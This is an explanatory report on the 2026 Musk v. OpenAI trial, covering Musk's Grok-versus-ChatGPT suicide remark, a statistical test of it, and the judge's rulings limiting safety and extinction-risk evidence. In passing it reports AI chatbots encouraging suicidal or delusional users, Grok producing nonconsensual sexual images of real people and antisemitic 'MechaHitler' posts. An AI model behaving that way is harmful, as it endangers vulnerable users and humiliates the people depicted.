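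Bizz Buzz reported that the California attorney general's office and European regulators had opened investigations, and that some governments had moved to restrict or block the technology. The Hans India described the restrictions as temporary. According to Particle.news, the investigations were still open when the transcript came out in late February, so officials had not yet settled whether xAI had broken the law.

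Musk and his companies faced more legal trouble later in the year. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Accused of Ingesting Real Child Abuse Material* (2026) reported in August that a lawsuit accused xAI of training Grok on confirmed child abuse material. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX. New Mexico alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored warnings from staff. These allegations deserve the same caution as the families' claims against OpenAI.

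The two sets of cases differ in what a plaintiff has to prove, though. When Grok generates a sexual image of a real woman without her consent, the image is itself a large part of the harm, and there is little doubt about where it came from. The legal argument is mainly about whether the user who asked for the image or the company whose product made it is responsible. A family suing over a suicide also has to show that the chatbot's words contributed to the death of someone who may have been ill for years. Causation is therefore easier to prove in the Grok image cases than in the ChatGPT death cases, but the families suing over ChatGPT allege a more severe harm, that it helped to kill people.

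The scandal damages the broader claim that Musk was using his sentence about suicide to support, which Mishra summarised as being that xAI "better prioritises safety". It does not refute the sentence itself, and it had not happened when he spoke. A company that put safety first would be expected to test whether its image generator would undress real people, and to prevent this before release rather than after millions of images. Musk's defenders could say that xAI was careful about conversations even though it was careless about images, but they would need evidence about the conversations, and Musk had offered only the absence of known deaths.

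### How surprising is zero?

That evidence is weak. If Grok has a twentieth of ChatGPT's users and is equally dangerous per user, we would expect only 0.25 Grok cases for the five suicides in the August and November lawsuits.

If cases are rare and independent of one another, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number and e is about 2.718. With *m* at 0.25, that chance is about 78%, so Musk could probably have said "nobody" even if Grok were exactly as dangerous as ChatGPT.

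The ratio of 20 is an assumption. It would give Grok about 40 million weekly users, compared with ChatGPT's 800 million. Grok's comparable figure is hard to determine because Grok is both a standalone product and part of X, and the total depends on whether someone who asks it a single question about a post counts as a user. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios.

| ChatGPT users per Grok user | Grok cases expected at an equal rate | Chance of no Grok cases |
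|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 5 | 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 95% |

Statisticians often call a result surprising if it would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a count of zero for Grok would be surprising only if Grok had at least about 60% as many users as ChatGPT.

The comparison was even weaker when Musk made it, because the Raines' case was the only one to count. If ChatGPT had 20 times as many users as Grok and both had the same rate of cases per user, the expected number for Grok would have been 0.05, and the chance of none about 95%. Even if they had the same number of users, there would have been a 37% chance of no Grok cases.

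The absence of Grok cases also doesn't rule out that Grok is much more dangerous than ChatGPT. At a ratio of 20, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cases if Grok were about 12 times as dangerous per user. The absence is weak evidence that Grok is harmless. Seeing no cases would be certain if Grok never contributed to a suicide and 78% likely if it were as dangerous as ChatGPT, which favours the first possibility by a factor of about 1.3. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise their probability that Grok is harmless from 50% to about 56%.

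The calculation estimates ChatGPT's rate from five lawsuits, a number so small that chance could easily have made it three or eight. It also assumes that the two chatbots have similar users. If more of ChatGPT's users are teenagers, or confide in it late at night, it will be involved in more deaths even if both chatbots give identical answers. Nor does the calculation adjust for ChatGPT's extra year on the market, which gave it more time to accumulate cases.

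The most important assumption may be that a family is equally likely to discover and sue over a death whichever chatbot was involved. After the Raines' case made the news, relatives of other ChatGPT users had reason to look through old conversations, and lawyers had a model to follow. Families of Grok users had no such example. If that made a Grok case less likely to surface, an official count of zero would be even less informative than the table implies. But a Grok case could also be more likely to surface, because Musk is so famous that a first suicide case against his company would attract enormous attention.

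### The better argument for Musk

The user numbers undermine Musk's comparison with Grok, but his accusation against ChatGPT, "they have because of ChatGPT", would be true if there were even one such case. If a jury found that ChatGPT had contributed substantially to Adam Raine's death, that half of the remark would be right, however many users Grok had and even if ChatGPT was no more dangerous than the average chatbot.

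Counting deaths is also a poor way to find a design fault, because a product can behave dangerously many times before anyone dies. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a later lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that, because it lacked safeguards, ChatGPT drove him deeper into the delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He survived, so a count of suicides would leave out his case, even though the fault he alleges is much the same as in several of the fatal cases.

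A court would examine that fault directly. In California, a jury deciding whether a design is defective can weigh its risks against the feasibility and cost of a safer one. The natural comparison is between ChatGPT as OpenAI released it and a version it could have released. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o helps the families, at least as an argument outside court, because it showed that a safer chatbot was possible by October 2025. The families would still have to show that a safer chatbot was feasible when their relatives were using GPT-4o, and that it would have made a difference.

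The allegations about how the faults arose are more relevant to Musk's own lawsuit. The November plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to beat Google. If it did, commercial competition had the effect Musk said he feared when he complained about OpenAI's partnerships, and that would support his complaint better than any count of deaths. It would not show that Grok is safer than ChatGPT. Researchers could test that by giving both chatbots the same long, troubled conversations and having clinicians rate the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

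## Trial date, claims and rulings on safety evidence before the jury sat

In late February, some outlets were still reporting a March trial date that the court had abandoned six weeks earlier. A month later, the judge ruled on both sides' requests about safety evidence and Grok.

### From March to April

Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to pause OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Later that month the two sides jointly proposed holding the trial in December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift*. She chose 16 March 2026 instead, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025) reported on 4 April. The start was later moved to 30 March, and that date still stood on 7 January 2026, when she heard arguments about whether the case needed a trial.

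MLex's *US trial between Musk, OpenAI set to begin April 27 in Oakland* (2026) reported on 13 January that the trial would now start on 27 April. The judge had scheduled 19 trial dates running to 22 May. MLex's summary gives no reason for the delay, but it can't have been the publicity about Musk's remark or the dispute over safety evidence, since both came more than a month later.

Reports also differ on whether the trial began on 27 or 28 April. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) set aside Monday 27 April for jury selection and barred opening statements before 28 April, so either date is defensible.

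### What happened to the fraud claims

Few of Musk's 26 claims reached the jury. Gonzalez Rogers had postponed his antitrust, unfair-competition and false-advertising claims, along with OpenAI's counterclaims, to a later stage. In October 2025 Musk dropped an implied-contract claim to keep one for unjust enrichment. The judge's January ruling removed two claims against Microsoft but left four against OpenAI and its leaders: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud.

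The two fraud claims were no longer part of the case when the trial opened. In January the judge had refused to dismiss them, writing that Brockman's private notes could be read as showing an intent to deceive and that a jury should decide whether Musk had reasonably relied on what he was told. The Next Web's *Musk’s case against OpenAI lands roughly in its first week* says she "dismissed" the claims, which wrongly suggests that she found them weak.

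Musk himself offered to drop the claims, in filings that MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reported on 21 April. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that he had asked to "streamline" the case. On 24 April the judge "allowed him to dismiss" the claims, according to *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026) from the legal news service Mealey's. Lawyers use "dismiss" both when a judge rejects a claim and when a plaintiff withdraws one, which may explain the confusion.

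Withdrawing the fraud claims reduced what Musk had to prove. He would have needed to show that Altman and Brockman knowingly made false promises to get him to rely on them, that he reasonably relied on them, and that he suffered a loss as a result. Without the fraud claims, he could win even if the two men had meant what they said in 2017 and changed their minds later.

In the same filings, Musk promised to seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled. The promise answered the suspicion that he wanted OpenAI's money, but it did less to answer OpenAI's charge that he wanted to damage a competitor, since xAI could benefit from a weaker OpenAI no matter who received the award.

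### The claims that remained

Mekelburg and Burnson counted two remaining claims, both against OpenAI and its leaders. The verdict form had a third, against Microsoft only. The table takes the elements from the judge's January order, the defendants from the verdict form as listed in Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, and the cut-off dates from the jury instructions as reported by Local News Matters.

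| Claim | Defendants | What Musk had to prove | Too late if he knew, or should have known, of the claim before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | He showed an intention to create a trust, with identifiable property and a charitable purpose, and the defendants breached it | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group PBC (the for-profit company) | The defendants received a benefit at his expense and unjustly kept it | 5 August 2022 |
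| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust | Microsoft | Microsoft actually knew of the breach and gave substantial help or encouragement | 14 November 2021 |

The defendants also raised two defences based on Musk's own behaviour. *Laches* bars a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has harmed the other side, and *unclean hands* bars a plaintiff whose unconscionable conduct is directly related to the claim.

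None of these elements concerned harm to ChatGPT's users, so safety evidence had to be relevant to another issue, such as OpenAI's original mission, Musk's motive for suing, or a witness's credibility.

OpenAI's mission gave Musk his best argument for introducing safety evidence. If he gave money specifically for the safe development of AI, the founders' early emails about safety could help prove the terms of the gift. But the useful evidence dated from the years when he was giving, and his last payment came in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. His opinion of the chatbot in 2025 could add almost nothing. He might have argued that releasing an unsafe product was itself a breach of the trust, but then he would have had to prove that ChatGPT was unsafe, and the trial would have had to examine many of the issues in the families' cases.

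The remark was potentially more useful to OpenAI on motive and credibility, because OpenAI could present it as a businessman praising his own product under oath. The federal rules also favoured OpenAI, since they let a party use an opponent's deposition freely but generally expect a party who can testify in person to do so. However, reading the passage aloud would have told nine jurors that people had apparently killed themselves because of ChatGPT.

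### Stuart Russell and the risk of catastrophe

Gonzalez Rogers spent four hours on 13 March hearing arguments about evidence. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI did not dispute the credentials of Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI argued that his opinions lacked adequate scientific support and were his personal views. When the judge said she would probably let him testify, OpenAI's lawyer asked her to at least exclude his view that AGI could threaten humanity's existence.

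According to the lawyer, Russell had put that risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. The lawyer said that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. The second objection is easier to understand when the risk is calculated over the full decade. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, so a juror who accepted Russell's range would put that chance at about 10% to 26%.

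The estimate was probably not Russell's own. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that such a risk existed, and confirmed that he did not adopt the probabilities himself. This meant he did not have to defend the numbers, but it also made them easier to exclude. An expert may explain an opinion reached through his own analysis, but he may not simply repeat what other people have said outside court, because the other side cannot question them.

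On 25 March, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued an order on all the disputed evidence. She let Russell testify that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, and that without more work on understanding and controlling it, it poses substantial risks of "misuse, systemic effects, and malfunction". He could also say that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. She found that the probabilities were hearsay and that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value as evidence.

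OpenAI had also objected that Russell offered no opinion on its safety practices, but Gonzalez Rogers did not think he needed one. She wrote that his general opinions were "directly related to Musk's theory of the case" and could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. Musk had drawn the same connection between profit and safety in his deposition. She also saw no unfair prejudice in the opinions, given that Musk had started his own for-profit AI company.

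"Substantial" and "catastrophic" risks are close enough that jurors could infer one from the other. The distinction was still sensible, because the chance of human extinction has little to do with whether a donation made in 2016 came with conditions. The ruling also did little to help anyone who wanted to raise the deaths. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is malfunctioning in the ordinary sense of the word, but Russell's permitted opinions were about AI in general and gave him no basis for telling jurors that ChatGPT had done so.

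### Grok, news reports and ketamine

The order dealt with ten motions in limine, which are requests to admit or exclude particular evidence. Musk had filed five, Microsoft three and OpenAI two. None concerned deaths linked to chatbots or the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, so the judge did not rule on whether jurors could hear about them.

Gonzalez Rogers largely denied Musk's request to exclude evidence about xAI and Grok, the motion most closely related to the remark. She called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant", particularly to how much it competed with OpenAI, and wrote that his credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue. She also declined to exclude 14 exhibits attached to the motion, including deposition testimony. But she would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI and the details of its articles of incorporation. Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair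 game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026) had already reported after the hearing that OpenAI could ask him what he stood to gain from the suit.

Her reasoning covered xAI as a business and a competitor. She mentioned Grok in describing Musk's request but made no separate ruling on Grok's safety record. OpenAI could therefore try to bring up the sexual images from January, and Musk's lawyers could object that the images were unrelated to competition or corporate structure.

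A ruling on news reports would have made the deaths harder to prove. OpenAI had asked the judge to exclude a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal as chief executive in 2023, and testimony quoting it. She agreed that the article was hearsay because nobody who wrote it would be testifying, and told both sides to apply the same approach to other disputes. Press reports about the Raines would have faced the same hearsay objection if Musk had offered them as proof that ChatGPT killed their son. She also excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he left, but allowed testimony about an Economist article on AI regulation because the two former OpenAI directors who wrote it had answered questions about it under oath.

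The judge did not allow OpenAI to ask Musk about ketamine, an anaesthetic that can cause hallucinations. Its lawyers wanted to suggest that the drug had affected his memory of the 2017 negotiations, but they had no other evidence that he had used it then and none about its effects. They could ask about his attendance at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, that year because it coincided with some of the negotiations.

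If a witness *opened the door* by giving testimony that made an excluded subject fair to pursue, the other side could ask the judge to reconsider any of these rulings while the jury was out of the room. Lawyers could also use excluded evidence to challenge a witness's truthfulness if they discussed it with her first. Musk therefore had a reason to be careful on the stand, since praising his own safety record might give OpenAI grounds to ask for more evidence about Grok.

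### Two phases and nine jurors

As late as 16 March, Gonzalez Rogers said she would not split the trial. She reconsidered in April after Musk changed the remedies he was asking for, a change OpenAI called a "legal ambush". *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reported on 16 April that all the parties had accepted her proposal for two phases. She ordered the split the next day, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026).

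In the liability phase, the advisory jury would say whether Musk had sued in time and proved his claims. In the remedies phase, the judge would decide without the jury what OpenAI and Microsoft had to pay or change. She later scheduled the remedies hearing to begin on 18 May, the day jurors were due to start deliberating, so she would be ready if Musk won. Because of the split, jurors would not decide whether Altman should lose his job. His handling of safety might have mattered more to that question than to the terms of Musk's gifts.

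Musk and the OpenAI defendants each had 24 hours to present their case on liability, including opening and closing arguments, and Microsoft had eight. Such limits discourage digressions, because time spent on Grok's images or ChatGPT's safeguards would leave less for the documents from 2017.

Jury selection took five hours on 27 April. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) described a pool of 40 people, many of whom disliked Musk. The judge excused one man who said he could not put his feelings about Musk aside, but refused other requests to remove people for bias. "The reality is that people don't like him," she said, adding that many did not like Altman either. Bloomberg Law reported that prospective jurors worried about lost jobs, the pace of AI development and the industry's motives. One nurse complained of having to double-check AI's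 work on medical records. Another prospective juror had started using ChatGPT instead of Google.

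## Musk's safety testimony and the limits the judge set, 28 to 30 April 2026

Musk was the first witness and testified for more than seven hours over three days, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). He told jurors more than once that AI might kill everyone. But none of the main courtroom reports mentions him telling them that people had committed suicide because of ChatGPT, or that nobody had because of Grok. After the jurors went home on 29 April, the judge ruled out questions about the safety of particular products, so the lawyers could not have asked him about either claim on his last day.

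### 28 April: Larry Page, Obama and "Terminator"

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, was the first to raise safety with the jurors, when he gave them three questions to ask themselves during the trial. According to The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026), the first was whether OpenAI's mission was charitable, meaning that it would stay a nonprofit and build safe, open-source AI for everyone's good. Much of Musk's testimony that day addressed this question. If jurors believed that he had funded OpenAI because he feared AI, they might more readily believe that his money came with conditions.

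The jury heard all of this testimony. Musk said he had "extreme concerns about AI", according to live notes by Lopatto and Robertson (2026) for The Verge, a technology news site. He said he had thought since the 1990s that AI might cure every disease and make everyone prosperous, or might kill everyone. He guessed that it would be as smart as any human by 2027.

He then described an argument with Larry Page. He had asked what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. Musk told jurors that OpenAI existed because of that insult. He had wanted the opposite of Google, which to him meant an open-source nonprofit.

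Musk's story told jurors why he had donated, but a donor's motive does not by itself set the terms of a gift. He also didn't tell it very well. Katie Baker, who watched his testimony for The Ringer, wrote that she might have missed the point if she had not already known it.

Musk also said that he had warned President Barack Obama about AI at a meeting in 2015 and had discussed AI safety over dinner with many people, including Altman, who agreed with him. He said he wanted a future like "Star Trek" rather than "Terminator", the film in which a military AI uses nuclear weapons against humanity.

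Musk's solution was to keep the technology away from people who hoped to make money from it. Axios quotes him as saying that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". If OpenAI did rush GPT-4o's safety tests, as the families allege, that would support his argument. But nonprofits also compete for researchers and prestige, and one that can't afford enough computing power may leave less careful companies to develop AGI.

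In a 2016 email, which Savitt raised the next day, Musk wrote that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was moving very fast and that OpenAI might not catch up. He thought that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, and added that the "sense of urgency is not as high". On the stand he called this speculation. The email is awkward for him because a lower sense of urgency is what is supposed to make a nonprofit safer.

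Musk also told jurors that he had wanted a larger share of the proposed for-profit company than his co-founders, partly to keep OpenAI on a course he considered safe. By this account, safety depended on who controlled OpenAI as well as whether it had investors. Savitt used this in cross-examination, implying, according to Axios, that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge.

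Musk said little that day about the effect of chatbots on the people who use them. He introduced the subject of AGI by remarking that computers and chatbots had reached the point where they "feel almost human". The families suing OpenAI make a similar observation as part of their criticism of ChatGPT's design. Musk also told jurors that AI could give them a good analysis of the case, but that they should be careful it didn't "hallucinate", or make things up.

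### 29 April: Savitt's questions about safety

Molo finished his questions the next morning and Savitt began the cross-examination, again in front of the jury. Most of Savitt's questions concerned money, control and the for-profit plans of 2017 and 2018. On safety, he tried to show that Musk had not behaved like someone who was afraid of AI, but did not argue that such fear was wrong.

Savitt asked Musk whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit, and Musk said that it "creates some safety risk". He answered "Yes" when Savitt asked whether xAI therefore suffered from that risk (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). In Lopatto and Robertson's (2026) summary, Musk's position was that the problem exists across the board.

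In the deposition, Musk had used Grok's record to suggest that his company was safer. In court, he admitted that it had the same weakness he criticized in OpenAI. Both statements could be true, because a company can be under pressure to cut corners without doing so. But Musk did not explain to jurors how xAI avoided cutting corners. Axios noted that he could decline to elaborate because SpaceX, xAI's owner, was planning to go public and was in a "quiet period", when securities rules restrict what a company may say.

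Musk said repeatedly that he did not object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". This is a fair answer to the charge that he was a hypocrite for founding xAI as a for-profit company. However, it makes safety less important to the lawsuit. Breaking a promise to remain a nonprofit would be just as serious if ChatGPT were perfectly safe, and any objection to letting investors profit from a dangerous technology would also apply to xAI.

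Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. According to Axios, Musk answered that the company could not be safe because it was trying to make a profit. That claim is much stronger than "some safety risk", and it would apply to xAI too. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk smiled and said, "Why would it be a card?"

Savitt meant a *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI publishes similar documents called "model cards", so the word "card" should have been familiar to Musk, though he may not have recognised the informal name "safety card". He gave jurors no sign that he knew how OpenAI tested its models. His opinion of the company's safety seemed to be based on a general belief about profit, much as his deposition remark about ChatGPT was based on what had "apparently" happened.

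Other questions bore more directly on Grok. Savitt asked whether it was important to give AI systems good values, and Musk agreed. When Savitt asked whether racist or sexist training material could do harm, Musk replied that reading something racist or sexist "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist". That is true of people, but the comparison with a chatbot is weak, because a language model learns by predicting its training text and picks up the prejudices in it unless its developers filter them out or correct them with further training. Savitt then mentioned a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which Musk and xAI were fighting.

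Savitt also suggested that AI might absorb human prejudices. Musk replied, "The biggest risk would be that AI kills us all," according to The Ringer. He may have been right, but Savitt had not asked him to rank the risks. In his deposition, Musk had brought up harm to individual ChatGPT users, but when the questions at trial pointed towards Grok, he treated that kind of harm as minor compared with extinction.

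Savitt also questioned Musk's record as a campaigner for AI safety. He asked whether anyone else had ever said that Musk's meeting with Obama was about AI safety, and whether any press report or White House statement supported that account. When Savitt asked whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, Musk could not say off the top of his head. Savitt then asked whether Musk had raised AI safety with the current president, and pointed out that Musk had been back to the Oval Office since his meeting with Obama.

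That last question probably had a second purpose. Musk had worked on cutting government spending for the Trump administration through DOGE, and The Ringer reported that a number of prospective jurors had written in their questionnaires that this was what they most disagreed with him about. Jurors had only Musk's word for the 2015 conversation because there were no other witnesses, though that does not show it never happened.

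Musk was also asked why xAI had used OpenAI's models in training its own if he considered them dangerous. According to Reuters, he replied that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". His answer did not explain why someone worried about OpenAI's models would follow that practice. But using the models did not necessarily contradict his concern, since a developer can use a chatbot to check answers while believing it is unsafe for a suicidal teenager.

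Savitt asked briefly about Grok. Axios wrote that nobody at the trial had yet mentioned Grok's racist posts or its sexual images of real people. After the jurors went home for the day, the lawyers argued over whether anyone could mention them.

### The dispute after jurors left on 29 April

Musk had spent two days presenting himself as an advocate of safe AI. With the jury out of the room, lawyers argued over whether his testimony meant he could be questioned about xAI's safety record.

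One of those matters was the July 2025 episode in which Grok, Musk's own chatbot, posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It would have contrasted sharply with Musk's testimony to jurors that AI needed good values and that racist training material need not do any harm.

Musk's side had a comparable example in the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Altman had apologised to the town because OpenAI had not flagged the attacker, who had used ChatGPT. The apology did not amount to an admission that the chatbot had caused the attack, but the failure he apologised for was close to the complaint in the Enneking suit, which also concerns OpenAI's failure to alert anyone.

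Gonzalez Rogers kept both out. According to Lopatto and Robertson, she ruled that the trial would not go into the safety details of any specific product. She allowed limited questions about safety and the profit motive because Musk had contrasted for-profit companies with nonprofits. OpenAI could ask how the need to make money might affect a company's approach to safety, but not about Grok's effects on particular people.

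The ruling covered both halves of Musk's remark. "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok" and "they have because of ChatGPT" are both claims about a product's safety record. To test either claim, the lawyers would have had to ask who had died, what the chatbot had told them and what safeguards it had. They could ask the permitted questions about profit without going into any of that.

Even without the ruling, OpenAI would have found it hard to use only the Grok half of Musk's remark. When one side reads part of a statement to the jury, the federal rules let the other side insist on any other part that jurors should in fairness consider with it. If Savitt had read out the Grok half to make Musk look self-serving, Molo could have asked for the rest of the sentence. Musk also had little reason to bring up the ChatGPT half himself, since that would have given OpenAI a strong argument for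 introducing MechaHitler and the sexual images.

Both sides could reasonably object to keeping all of this out. Musk's theory was that the pursuit of profit makes AI companies careless, and without examples of what their products had done, jurors could judge only how plausible it sounded. OpenAI could argue that Musk had invited questions about his own company's conduct by presenting himself as a guardian of safety.

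But examples would not have tested the theory very well. Both companies were seeking profits, so comparing their scandals could not show what a nonprofit would have done differently. Jurors would also have needed evidence about how each company trained and monitored its chatbot. The judge had already refused in March to allow a "mini-trial" about xAI, and this evidence would have required one for each company, on a question that was not on the verdict form.

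### The argument over extinction on 30 April

The lawyers were still arguing about the limits on safety evidence the next morning, before the jury came in. Stuart Russell, Musk's AI expert, was due to testify. Molo had prepared a slide for him that referred to the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI objected that the judge's March order did not allow it.

The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site, reported Molo's reply that the order barred only numerical estimates of the chance of extinction. That reading was hard to defend because the order had excluded the opinion itself as well as the probabilities. Gonzalez Rogers said that he could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

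Molo also argued on grounds other than the wording of the order. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that he said experts all over the world held this opinion, and that he called keeping it from jurors "more than a little ironic." He pointed out that OpenAI described itself as a company trying to prevent such dangers. "We all could die because of AI," he said. The judge answered, "I believe you may believe that."

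The point about OpenAI's own description of itself was good. If its founders set it up to prevent a catastrophe, jurors could hardly understand its mission without knowing what the founders feared. But Musk had already told the jurors about that fear. Russell's opinion would have helped them decide whether the fear was justified, and the case did not depend on that. A charity that protects a town from floods owes its donors the same duties whether or not a flood is likely.

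Gonzalez Rogers then applied Molo's point about irony to Musk. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes her as saying that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same field, and that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". She made this remark about public opinion without the jury present, and it was not a finding about Musk. The day before, jurors had heard Musk admit that xAI carried the same risk.

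"This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the judge said, nor was it about "whether or not AI has damaged humanity". She said a federal court might hold such a trial one day, but she would not let the lawyers get "sidetracked" in this one. She accepted that safety was an issue in the case, "but there are boundaries".

The judge was talking about extinction, but her reasoning applied at least as well to the deaths involving ChatGPT. Musk could connect the risk of catastrophe with the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015, but he could not connect those reasons with deaths involving a chatbot released seven years later. The families could already pursue their claims in the California state courts.

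*Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that Musk "managed to skirt" the judge's warning when he told jurors about his fears. That puts events in the wrong order, because the testimony it quotes, including his "extreme concerns" and his prediction about AGI, dates from 28 April, two days before the warning. The March order had limited what Russell could say as an expert, but Musk was describing why he founded OpenAI, which was part of his case.

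### What jurors heard on Musk's last day

After the jury came in, Savitt stayed within the new limits and kept his questions about Grok to openness. Musk admitted that xAI had not made its most advanced versions of Grok open source but said it would, according to Field, Robertson and Lawler (2026) in The Verge's notes for the day. Savitt also showed that in an old email exchange, Musk had replied "yup" to a comment that it might make sense for OpenAI to become less open as AI advanced.

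Musk was then asked about the 2023 pause letter, which had led to his remark about suicide in the deposition. This time, when asked why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI, he played down the letter's importance and did not compare xAI's safety record with OpenAI's.

This was the most obvious moment for Musk to repeat the remark, but he may have had several reasons not to. Savitt's question was narrower than the one in his deposition, where the questioner suggested that Musk's concern for safety served his business. The previous afternoon's ruling also made it risky to compare the two chatbots. And although Musk had argued with Savitt for hours on 29 April, Field and colleagues described him as noticeably more subdued by now and more willing to answer yes or no.

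Savitt then read out a post in which Musk promised that AI and robots would make the future "amazing", and Musk agreed that he promoted xAI with that message. He said he had also said there were many possible futures, some good and some bad, and that he thought it better to err on the side of optimism. The message seemed at odds with his warnings, but the two are consistent, since someone can expect a technology to do a great deal of good and still think it might end in disaster.

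Savitt also asked about Musk's companies one by one, and Musk agreed that each was for-profit and benefited society. The answers weakened his argument that profit and safety conflict, although a company can be useful and still take too many risks. He also brought out that Musk and a group of for-profit investors had offered to buy OpenAI's assets in February 2025. When Savitt asked why Musk had never set up another nonprofit to develop AGI, Musk replied that he had already created one, OpenAI, and asked why he would create another. The Mendocino Voice thought this answer was his best moment under cross-examination.

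A few hours after Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that the expert could not discuss extinction, the subject came up again in front of the jury, partly because of a question she asked. Savitt had earlier quoted Musk as talking about building an "AI-enabled robot army" at Tesla. Molo, questioning his client again, asked whether he had meant a military one. Musk said that he had not, and that anyone making a lot of robots had to make sure they did not turn into a "Terminator situation". Gonzalez Rogers asked him to sum up the film in a sentence. "Worst-case situation is AI kills us all, I suppose," he said.

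### Whether the jury heard the remark

OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's deposition several times during these three days, but no published account from the courtroom reports that they raised the remark. Savitt quoted the deposition to show that Musk was wrong to say he gave OpenAI about $100 million, and to establish when his payments stopped. He also used it to show that Musk had discussed merging OpenAI with Tesla.

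Savitt made his sharpest use of the deposition when he questioned Musk about a four-page term sheet that Altman had sent him in 2018, outlining the proposed for-profit company. Musk told jurors that he had read only a highlighted warning at the top. Digitpatrox's *Elon Musk's worst enemy in court is Elon Musk*, a repost of an article from The Verge, describes how Savitt then showed that Musk had said in the deposition, "I don't think I read this term sheet." Musk raised his voice and insisted that he had read the headline. Savitt returned to the contradiction the next day.

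These passages all supported points OpenAI wanted to prove, such as how much Musk gave and how early he knew about the for-profit plans. The remark would not have helped prove either point. It also did not clearly contradict his testimony, because Musk could believe both that profit creates risks at xAI and that nobody has died because of Grok. To use the remark as a contradiction, Savitt would have needed Musk to tell jurors something like "Grok is no safer than ChatGPT", and Musk said nothing that strong in the published accounts.

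The live notes and news reports don't prove that suicide went unmentioned, because they are not a transcript and reporters could have missed a brief reference to it. Reporters also mishear things. NTD has the judge telling Molo that his client was "eviscerating" a company in the field, but Fortune and Reuters both have "creating", which makes much more sense.

It seems unlikely, though, that all the reporters in the room would have ignored Musk telling a jury that his competitor's chatbot had caused suicides. The remark had made headlines two months earlier, and many of the reporters covered the technology industry. The Verge's notes are detailed enough to include a spectator who put on a sleep mask and tried to nap. Axios was looking for any mention of Grok's scandals and said that there had been none by the end of 29 April.

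The jury could still have heard the remark after Gonzalez Rogers excused Musk on 30 April. The lawyers could call him back (Newsday, 2026) or raise his deposition with other witnesses.

### Who gained from the exclusion

Evidence about particular products could have badly hurt Musk's case if the judge had allowed it. He had no written contract setting the terms of his gifts, and he told Savitt that no lawyer had drawn up conditions for them, so his case depended heavily on whether jurors believed him. OpenAI's lawyers had called the case "a pageant of hypocrisy" in their opening statement. Grok's antisemitic posts and sexual images would have given them a strong example, and Musk would have had to explain the material to jurors, many of whom already disliked him.

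OpenAI probably had more to lose. According to The Ringer, most jurors said they had no opinion of Altman, even those who used ChatGPT. Evidence about a teenager's death or a mass shooting could therefore have changed their view of him a great deal, whereas for many people MechaHitler would only have been another reason to dislike Musk. The allegations against ChatGPT were also more serious because they concerned deaths, while Grok had produced offensive posts and images that humiliated real people.

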